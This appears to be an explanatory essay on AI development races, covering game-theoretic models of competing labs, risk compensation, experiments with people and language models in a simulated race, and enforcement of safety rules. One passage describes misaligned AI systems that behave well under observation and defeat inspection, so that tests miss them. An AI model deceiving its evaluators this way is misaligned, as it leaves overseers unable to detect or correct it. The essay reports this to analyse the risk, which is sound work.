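The model covers a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. The hazard builds up with every month that a system of a given capability is in use, and each step up to a stronger system adds more. Safety knowledge reduces both parts of the hazard. At the baseline rate, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would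 have been.

The key quantity is the value of a month, which is how much the cumulative hazard falls if the takeoff period lasts one month longer. A value of 1% means the extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

Suppose that N labs are level and one of them considers finishing a month earlier. Its system produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the danger rises by one Nth of the value of a month. In return, the lab gets its payoff sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate. It also has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against any one rival by e^κ, so κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. If π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, a month of lead raises the lab's expected payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab accepts a month of delay only if the reduction in danger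 is at least as large as the two gains it gives up:

value of a month / N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π / N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together. The hurdle is then only r, because no lab loses ground to the others and together they take the whole hazard into account.

Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. The racing hurdle is then 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the 0.25% under a common rule. The difference in outcomes is just as large:

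| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs that count all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing labs with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

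Such a fast race requires both the contest and the uncounted hazard. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds needs only a third as much private gain to justify the same speed, so the effects of the two causes multiply.

The inputs are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about alignment difficulty. Gan then chose κ so that racing labs would put exactly half of their computing into research. The 8.3% is the hurdle that produces that split, and nobody has measured it in real labs.

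With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the same procedure gives a racing hurdle of 1.7%, about seven times the common rule's. The gap between the two probabilities of catastrophe shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. The algebra implies that the racing hurdle is higher than the common rule's, but how much higher depends on the inputs.

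Each lab in Gan's model also has to pick one research share for the whole period, so it can't respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of that response lets firms sustain pacing. Real labs can respond to each other, at least when they can see what the others are doing, so Gan's model may understate how much labs could restrain themselves without a rule.

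Adding labs raises both parts of the hurdle. The hurdle is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. With two labs, the labs put 11% of their computing into research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't change with the number of labs, so each lab's system accounts for less of the danger as labs are added. If each system is instead equally dangerous however many labs there are, adding labs may lead each one to slow down. The total danger still rose in the cases Gan calculated, which had up to five labs.

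### What one lab's restraint achieves

In Gan's model, a lab that holds back removes its own part of the hazard, even if its rivals keep racing. If one of the three labs cut its research to the common-rule level, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. Most of that drop comes directly from the one lab's slowdown, since the probability would fall to about 61% even if the rivals stayed at 50%. A common rule holding all three labs to the same level would reduce the probability to 6%.

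A lab that slowed down alone would cut the risk of catastrophe by 18 points, but it would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33% to about 1%. It would also be tempted to speed up again, because a month of delay at the common-rule pace reduces the hazard by only 0.25%, and a racing lab would need a reduction of 8.3% to accept the delay. A voluntary pledge to slow down would fail for this reason, and Gan expects still less from the White House accord of September 2026, which lets each lab set its own speed.

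In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of what a lab stands to gain, and speed up if it is small. With the baseline numbers, they don't respond. The Harris School of Public Policy article, however, reports that if one firm credibly commits to safer and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In both models, the commitment has to be one the firm can't easily abandon.

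In principle, openness could replace a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's systems equally. Each lab would then take into account all the hazard it added, and Gan shows that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals, so they would bring only some of this benefit.

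### When safety research achieves less

Gan's closest test of alignment difficulty varies the safety yield, which is how much a month of safety research reduces later danger. A lower yield means harder alignment. The contest stays the same, and so does the danger that systems would pose without any safety knowledge.

| Safety yield | Racing labs' research share | Racing risk | Common-rule risk | Gap in percentage points |
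|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 95% | 44.0% | 3.5% | 41 |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 59.1% | 4.3% | 55 |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 66.1% | 4.9% | 61 |
| Baseline | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% | 69 |
| Three quarters | 95% | 89.1% | 7.4% | 82 |

At first, the racing labs slow down, as expected if visible danger slows a race. They cut their research from 95% to 50% as the yield falls from double the baseline to the baseline. But when the yield falls further, to three quarters of the baseline, they raise their research back to 95%.

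The reversal happens because the value of a month depends on both how much danger lies ahead and how much of it a month of safety research removes. When alignment is easy, there is little danger left to remove, and when it is hard, a month of research removes only a small part of the danger while the lab remains exposed to the systems it already has. The value of a month is therefore highest at intermediate difficulty, and for racing labs the baseline is close to that peak. At three quarters of the baseline yield, the value of a month stays below 8.3% at every research share, so a lab won't want to slow down however fast it is racing. The value does reach the common rule's 0.25%, so labs under the rule slow even further, from 0.06% to 0.01% of their computing, and their risk rises by less than two points.

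So speed doesn't rise or fall steadily with alignment difficulty, but the gap between racing and coordination widens at every step in the table. This supports the four-step argument's conclusion that uncoordinated developers do worst where alignment is hard, but through different reasoning. The racing hurdle doesn't depend on the safety yield. A lab that delays by a month loses the same advantage whether alignment is hard or easy, but the amount of safety the delay adds changes.

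Faster racing also explains little of the increase in risk. If the labs had kept their research at 50%, the drop in yield would still have raised the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 86%. Raising research to 95% adds another three percentage points. Most of the harm comes from labs failing to slow down when slowing down would still have worked.

The gap cannot widen indefinitely. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the labs' exposure to dangerous systems, and Gan finds that even a common rule would not slow them down in that case. At half the baseline yield, Gan's search found no equilibrium in which all three labs chose the same research share, so the model gives no clear prediction for that case. Coordination is most valuable when alignment is hard but safety research still makes useful progress.

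Harder alignment could also make systems more dangerous to begin with, which would give racing labs more reason to slow down. If the hazard doubled at every level of capability and the yield stayed the same, the value of a month would double too, and more months would clear the 8.3% hurdle. Gan's comparison of a 75% and a 25% danger can't show this effect, because Gan adjusts κ each time to keep the labs' research at 50%. Difficulty could therefore restrain the labs or speed them up, depending on whether it mainly raises the danger or slows safety research.

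### Spending safety on speed

Gan's labs also speed up when the safety yield rises above the baseline, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Economists call responses like that of Gan's labs risk compensation. When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously and lose some of the added safety. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, although it seems to be strong in NASCAR, where driving slightly faster can win a race.

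Risk compensation can occur without a rival. Suppose a single developer chooses how far to push capability, C, and avoids a catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work. If it avoids a catastrophe, its payoff is C + k, where k is how much better a world without the technology is than a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is less than k.

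If k is zero, the developer doubles C whenever S doubles, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe stays at 37%. If k is 1, the developer builds nothing when S is 1, so there is no danger. When S is 2, it builds something and has a 61% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. When S is 4, that chance falls to 47%. Safety work makes a catastrophe more likely in this case because it makes more capable systems worth building. Similarly, airplanes as unreliable as the Wright brothers' first prototypes would kill few people today because hardly anyone would board one.

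This stops once the developer has no use for more capability. If C cannot go above 3, raising S from 4 to 8 leaves C unchanged and increases the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 47% to 69%. Air travel seems to have reached that point long ago. Passengers would gain little from more reckless flying, so further safety work has made flights safer. AI developers are probably further from that point, since a much more capable system could be worth far more to them. But safety work can speed them up only if danger is currently holding them back, so it can't speed up a developer that is already racing as fast as it can.

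Gan finds that three racing labs respond to a higher safety yield by racing faster, which cancels part of the gain. Raising the yield by a quarter would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they raise their research share to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the three higher yields in the table, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. It also cancels part of the benefit of requiring more safety research. If every lab has to use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, all the labs put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The risk still falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

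In this model, alignment methods that work better or take fewer resources are therefore still worth having, even though developers use some of the benefit to move faster. The worst case is safety work that looks more effective than it is, such as training that improves an AI system's test scores without making it safer outside the tests. Developers may then speed up without having the safety improvement they think they have.

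## Whether developers see the danger and respond to it

The models so far assume that every developer knows exactly how dangerous its systems are. Real developers have to estimate the danger from tests, incidents and theory, and only those who believe the danger is real have a reason to slow down. If harder alignment raises the danger but not developers' estimates of it, they have no new reason to slow down.

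### Evidence that a capable system could hide

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new system is misaligned and will stop if the chance is above 10%. It runs tests that never raise a false alarm, and the system passes. How much this result should reassure the developer depends on how often the tests catch a misaligned system.

| Chance that the tests catch a misaligned system | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | Decision |
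|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | Continue |
| 50% | 11% | Stop |
| 10% | 18% | Stop |

Weak tests do no harm if developers know they are weak, but developers can measure a test's strength only on failures they already know about, such as faults they have planted in older models. At the hard levels of Martin's scale, systems behave well under observation and defeat inspection, so tests that worked on older models may miss most of the important failures.

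Suppose harder alignment raises the initial chance of misalignment to 50% and cuts the share of misaligned systems that tests catch to 10%, while the developer still believes the tests catch 90%. After a clean result, the developer will put the chance of misalignment at 9%, when the correct figure is 47%. It will continue because 9% is below its limit, even though it began with a much higher estimate than in the easier world.

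If models develop bad goals before they become good at hiding them, developers will see failures in weaker systems, which will warn them that alignment is hard. The problem is worst if models become able to deceive first.

### The most optimistic developer

Weak evidence also leaves room for disagreement. Suppose five developers put the chance of catastrophe from the next system at 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 50%, and each will stop if its own estimate is above 10%. Four stop, but the developer with the 5% estimate continues, even though the average estimate is 26%.

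The risk that someone continues by mistake grows with the number of developers. Suppose the true danger is well above 10%, but each developer independently has a 20% chance of estimating it below 10% and continuing. The chance that at least one continues is then 20% with one developer, 67% with five, and 89% with ten. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, whether the action happens depends on the most favorable estimate in the group.

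The other four developers now face a rival that will go ahead whatever they do, so the danger gives them much less reason to hold back. The one with the 15% estimate might decide that the world is safer if it wins instead, and start again. The industry will therefore move at least as fast as the optimistic developer, and the others may end up matching its pace.

The optimist could be right. It may have better methods than the others, or know something they don't. If the disagreement comes from different information, sharing that information should reduce it. If the optimist moved halfway to the average, its estimate would rise from 5% to 15.5%, which is enough for all five developers to stop. A new finding would also be enough if it were a little more than twice as likely when the system is dangerous as when it is safe, provided that the optimist accepts it.

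Disagreement that comes from different assumptions is harder to resolve, because each side interprets the same finding differently. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders understand the uncertainty differently even within one government, and that the gaps in understanding between countries are even more dangerous.

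### Reasons to doubt bad news

A developer that has spent heavily on computing and promised investors rapid growth would lose a lot if it concluded that its next system was too dangerous to build. Its chips would sit idle, and its shares, including those its employees hold, would fall. This can bias its estimate of the danger even if nobody lies, because people may check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

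If a test catches a misaligned system half the time, a developer that runs it once has a 50% chance of missing the problem. If the developer reruns the test up to three times after an alarm, looking for a mistake, and accepts the first clean result, that chance rises to 94%. Each rerun looks like diligence, and because real tests do raise false alarms, the developer always has an innocent explanation.

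Estimates of the space shuttle's risk varied with people's jobs. In an appendix to the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. In all, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Managers had more reason to want frequent launches, but they were also further from the hardware, so the case doesn't prove that their wishes shaped their estimates.

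The size of this bias in AI companies is unknown, and there are pressures against it, since a company with a large investment also has a lot to lose in an accident. But the bias would matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, and the evidence is likely to be ambiguous if alignment is hard.

### What rivals know about each other

Formal models of races cover uncertainty about who is ahead more fully than uncertainty about danger. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states may be unsure of their own or each other's capability, but they always know exactly how much a given amount of safety work reduces the danger.

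Total ignorance of capabilities is relatively safe because a state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners will help it, and it knows that its rival is equally unsure. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when luck matters little. In one worked example, this requires that abandoning all safety work multiply a state's odds of winning by more than about 400. By comparison, in the earlier example, where a month's lead multiplied the odds by 1.16, a year's lead multiplies them by about six.

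The historical cases in the paper fit this pattern loosely. The Soviet Union publicly revealed a close race when it launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States hurried to respond, failing in a first attempt that December and launching its own satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Both cases have other explanations. For example, South Africa's neighbors might have been unable to race even if they had known.

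Beliefs about a rival can also outweigh known doubts about safety. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller and others remained worried until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

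Stafford and colleagues add learning to the race. Each state gradually learns to understand the technology, and the better it understands a version, the more safely it can deploy it. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits may become safer, but its rival may deploy first.

In one example, one state is ahead, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and each state has a 25% chance of learning more in each period. What they do depends on the chance that the most powerful version will cause a disaster each time a state deploys it:

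- Below about 17%, both states deploy it at every stage.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back until it catches up.
- Above about 20%, the leader can wait as well, and if the other state catches up, both use a weaker version.

The overall risk is therefore lowest when the most powerful version is either very safe or very dangerous. Risk is higher in between, where the technology is dangerous enough to cause a disaster but not enough to deter anyone. These figures describe the safest equilibrium, so real states could face a higher risk.

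Great danger has no benefit if the states don't recognize it, a possibility the model leaves out. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 30%, but both states believe it is 15%. They would treat the technology as fairly safe, deploy at every stage, and run twice the risk they had accepted. Learning helps only if the states learn how dangerous the technology is.

### Whether a rival will stop

A developer that recognizes the danger still has to judge whether its rival recognizes it too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh measure trust as the probability that a rival is rational rather than a "crazy type" that never stops. Firms in their model learn that a rival has stopped after a random delay, whereas firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are slow to see each other's hidden internal models.

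A rational firm that doesn't believe in the danger would behave just like the crazy type. In the paper's main example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. If the firm thinks the hazard is below 0.5, it will keep developing even if its rival stops. So disagreement about alignment difficulty reduces trust between firms even if each considers the other rational.

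The hazard in the example is 1. The paper's formulas also give results for other hazards, with everything else the same:

| Hazard | Chance of disaster per unit of time | Average delay beyond which both may race forever, even with full trust | Trust below which both always race forever, if the average delay is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45% | 7 | 38% |
| 1 | 63% | 15 | 9% |
| 2 | 86% | 35 | 2% |

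When the danger is greater, firms can tolerate slower news and need much less trust to stop, because racing forever is worth so little that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth taking. This strongly supports the reply from visible danger, but the effect depends on how great the firms believe the danger is. If the hazard is 2 but both firms think it is 0.6, they need 38% trust instead of 2%. If they think it is 0.4, they will not stop at any level of trust.

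When trust is only slightly above the minimum, the firms may either both stop at once or both race forever. With a hazard of 1 and an average delay of 2, both outcomes are equilibria when trust is between about 9% and 17%. Above 17%, a firm can gain by stopping first. At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%. But one firm's restraint doesn't prevent the disaster if its rival is the type that never stops.

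In this example, faster news backfires only when trust is very low. At 8% trust, the equilibrium in which both stop at once disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.3, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider danger that continues after everyone stops, as it might if the systems already in use were unsafe. A firm's incentive to stop then depends on how much further development adds to the danger, compared with the danger it already faces. Suppose each unit of development adds 0.1 to the hazard and the discount rate is 0.1. If the existing hazard is 0.1, a firm stops once another unit of development would raise its profits by less than 50%. If the existing hazard is 0.9, it continues until the gain is below 10%, because it has less of a future to protect. Developers could therefore race for longer if they discovered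 that deployed systems are dangerous, but they could stop if they discovered that the next system would be much worse.

### People in a simulated race

The experiment with 338 people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is also a rare test of how people respond when they can see the danger. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The unsafe action was faster, so it made a player more likely to finish ahead.

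Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum fixed at 10%, 60% or 90% for each pair. The screen showed each player's current risk in every round.

| Maximum risk | Share of unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner with that share |
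|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 6% |
| 60% | 56% | 33% |
| 90% | 56% | 51% |

The researchers had planned to compare maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and found no difference in how often players made unsafe choices. These results surprised them, so they later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. Players in that group made unsafe choices more often than players in either of the others, by a margin that only just reached statistical significance. People therefore responded to danger, but weakly. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% reduced unsafe choices by eight percentage points, and raising it to 90% reduced them no further.

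The rules partly explain this. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. Even when the maximum setback risk is 90%, that round carries a risk of only 10%, because the maximum applies only to a player who is unsafe in every round. The player can expect about 99 units from one unsafe round, compared with 59 from staying safe throughout.

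The link with the rival's last move was stronger. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice between gambles, predicted almost nothing.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe action. In a fuller analysis, they were less likely to choose it after a round in which both players had been safe, but this result was barely significant and depended on whether the analysis included the player's first choice. The evidence better supports the explanation that players copy their rivals, though that also needs confirmation.

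In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the loser of the race kept whatever they had earned, whereas in an AI catastrophe a careful developer can lose everything because of a careless one. An extension of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues suggests that this shared risk would weaken restraint. In one case, two evenly matched, extremely hostile states race without luck or any knowledge of their capabilities, and full safety sets a state back by as much as the whole range of capability. The chance of disaster is then 50% when only the winner's precautions matter. It rises to 75% when both states' precautions matter equally, because each still bears the full setback from its own precautions but controls only half of the result. But some people who would gamble with their own money might refuse to gamble with everyone else's. An experiment with private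 risk can't measure either effect.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves, with 60 player records for each model. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe action 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time.

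Claude Opus 5 responded to the danger far more sharply than people did. It chose the unsafe option in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people's choices barely changed. An evolutionary model of the game predicts rates close to Claude's, with 99% unsafe choices at the lowest risk and 2% at the highest. Pham and colleagues also found that human players used a much wider variety of strategies than any one AI model, so an AI model can match the human average without behaving like a person.

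The models' caution depended heavily on how the researchers described their role. When the description of the company's executive changed from very cautious to very willing to take risks, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that received the full set of descriptions. A model that looks careful in this game may only be following its prompt. In races with three to five players, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals, but this was a small pilot of two models.

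It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The study's results are weak evidence of how AI companies behave. They would be more directly relevant if companies or governments asked language models for advice on whether to race, since the wording of the request might determine the answer.

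### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether people would cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe. They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips, ten worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

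When the students knew the group needed 150 chips, most groups avoided the loss. They also did well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be from 100 to 200 chips, contributions fell sharply and most groups failed, even though they had often agreed on ambitious targets.

The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the group has 149, one more €1 chip saves its owner €15, so contributing it is an easy choice. The students are in a trust dilemma, since each wants to contribute if the others contribute enough. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to its owner, or 20 cents with the five-cent payment, which doesn't justify giving up €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the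 group as a whole. The uncertainty turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, although the average threshold and the size of the loss are the same.

For AI, the two kinds of uncertainty are roughly about how bad a catastrophe would be and how capable a system must be to cause one. This evidence suggests that uncertainty about severity would do little harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the capability threshold could destroy it. If developers knew the level of capability at which systems became uncontrollable, each would have a clear reason to stop just short of it. If that level could lie anywhere in the next several generations of models, each generation carries only part of the danger, but a developer that skips one bears all of the resulting delay.

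Harder alignment probably increases this uncertainty as well as the danger, since tests reveal less and theory is less settled. In the experiment, restraint depends roughly on the size of the loss divided by the width of the range. With a €15 loss, a student gains by giving up a €1 chip only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. With a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to be at least €95, more than six times as large, and the students would still have to trust each other to get past the first 100. Doubling the danger therefore doesn't increase restraint if the uncertainty doubles too.

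A 2014 follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg supports this reasoning. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide. Students playing for small payments are in a very different position from AI developers, who, unlike the students, can revise their plans as they learn. But the result suggests that research into where the danger begins could help developers hold back, even if it made no system safer.

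## Whether mandates can offset the higher cost

A binding rule applies whatever a developer believes, so it can restrain even one that sees no danger. If the rule also equally delays all developers that obey it, the size of the alignment tax no longer affects which of them wins.

Developers may even want such a rule. In the earlier example of two evenly matched developers competing for a prize of 100, the race is worth 50 to each if both take the twelve-month safety measure and 30 if both skip it, so both gain from a mandate unless the delay itself lowers each one's payoff by more than 20. A company can therefore ask for regulation and keep racing without contradicting itself. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only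 14 days, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents as a sign of pressure from investors to keep pace. Amodei replied that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this kind of gap, since a company will accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too.

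### How large a penalty has to be

A developer could still get ahead by secretly breaking the rule. Let G be what it gains by doing so, after subtracting its own expected loss from the added danger. Let q be the chance that the regulator catches it, and F the penalty if it does. Evasion then brings in G and costs q × F on average, so the developer obeys if

q × F > G

The penalties below use the earlier numbers, in which skipping the measure adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost the developer 500.

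| Length of the measure | Net gain from evasion (G) | Penalty needed if the regulator catches half of evaders | Penalty needed if it catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Below zero | None | None |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 months | 11 | 22 | 55 |
| 12 months | 26 | 52 | 130 |

A twelve-month safety measure needs a penalty 26 times as large as a three-month one, because the developer's own fear of disaster offsets nearly all of the gain from skipping three months of work but only a small part of the gain from skipping twelve. If the regulator catches only a fifth of evaders, the penalty for skipping the longest measure has to be larger than the whole prize.

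A smaller penalty can deter a developer that believes skipping a safety measure is dangerous. If skipping the twelve-month measure added 6 points to the chance of disaster instead of 2, the net gain from skipping it would fall to 6, and a penalty of 12 would be enough with a 50% chance of detection. Deterring a developer that saw no danger would take a penalty of 72. Enforcement therefore has to be strong enough to deter the most optimistic developer, which is also the one most likely to evade the mandate.

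The condition assumes that a developer keeps its lead after the regulator catches it. If the regulator can also cancel the lead, for instance by making the developer stop and complete the measure, the evader gains only when it escapes detection. The condition becomes

q × F > (1 − q) × G

If the regulator can stop a project, the necessary penalty for the twelve-month measure drops from 52 to 26 when it catches half of evaders, but only from 130 to 104 when it catches a fifth. This power therefore helps most when inspections are good. It also avoids the problem that a developer that has already built an overwhelmingly powerful system may never pay a fine.

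### Europe's maximum fine

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

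Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 47% since the previous quarter. If a safety measure had delayed that growth by a month, the company would have taken in about $2 billion less that quarter, or about $5.4 billion less if the delay had been three months. The maximum fine would therefore roughly cancel the gain from a one-month lead if the Commission were certain to impose it, or from a two-week lead if the chance were 50%. This comparison overstates the gain because it counts revenue rather than profit (Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter) and assumes that one delayed model would hold back all of the company's growth. But it also leaves out later quarters and any chance of winning a lasting lead, which is most of the prize in the race models.

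A fast-growing company could also face a maximum fine below $2 billion, because the Act bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would bring the maximum fine to about $170 million. A start-up with almost no revenue would face a maximum of €15 million, however valuable the system it was building.

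The Commission's power to restrict access to the European market may deter developers more than the fine. If a company earned a fifth of that $68 billion in Europe, losing that market for a year would cost it $13.6 billion in revenue, nearly seven times the maximum fine. The Act mostly requires testing, risk assessment, incident reporting and security, which need not delay a project by many months. The fine may be large enough to enforce those duties but far too small to enforce a long pause.

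### What American proposals would require

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts and accepts the reasoning behind a mandate, writing that commercial competition does drive a race to the bottom. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, describes the parts in more detail:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
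- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Developers could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

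The time a developer loses to the waiting period depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. If the model would have made capability research 25% faster, the developer spends the 90-day wait on work that would have taken 72 days with it, and so loses 18 days. The loss is 45 days if the model would have doubled the speed of research, and 81 days if it would have multiplied it by ten. The tax is therefore light while AI contributes little to AI research, and approaches the full 90 days as AI takes over the work. This targets the tax well, because it is heaviest when the rule matters most, but that is also when developers are most tempted to evade the rule. They could break it without releasing anything, which would be hard to detect from outside, so the waiting period depends on the evaluators inside the companies.

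Alignment difficulty has a larger effect on the last part of the plan, which requires developers to show matching gains in safety. The 90-day wait has a fixed length, but a developer under this requirement must wait until it has made those gains, which could take years if alignment is hard. A strict version could amount to a general pause, which Amodei opposes as "both infeasible and undesirable."

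Congress has three main proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
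| Standards | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Direct limits on the pace of development | None | None | The government may require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The bills would tax different activities. Requiring approval before release delays a developer's revenue, but it doesn't slow the race much if the developer can keep using the unreleased model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use too. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to keep meaningful human oversight of their work. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as the power to ban fully automated AI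 research.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. In the race models, this raises a developer's own loss in a disaster, so it discourages corner-cutting even when the regulator doesn't detect it. Liability works best for moderate accidents, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe. The bill also includes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the enforcement condition, the emergency power could matter more than the penalties unless the penalties are very large.

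The bill's emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Takeoff also lasts 18 months in Li Gan's baseline for three racing labs, so if the bill passed at the start of takeoff, those measures would not apply until the end.

In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were a promising idea, but that requiring them at every company would take legislation.

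### Who shapes the rule

A mandate that puts no developer at a disadvantage to the others can still be a heavy burden on all of them. A higher alignment tax therefore gives them a stronger shared interest in weakening the law, even if none of them would break it. Lobbying is also safer than evasion because it is legal, and a developer that succeeds doesn't have to hide the result.

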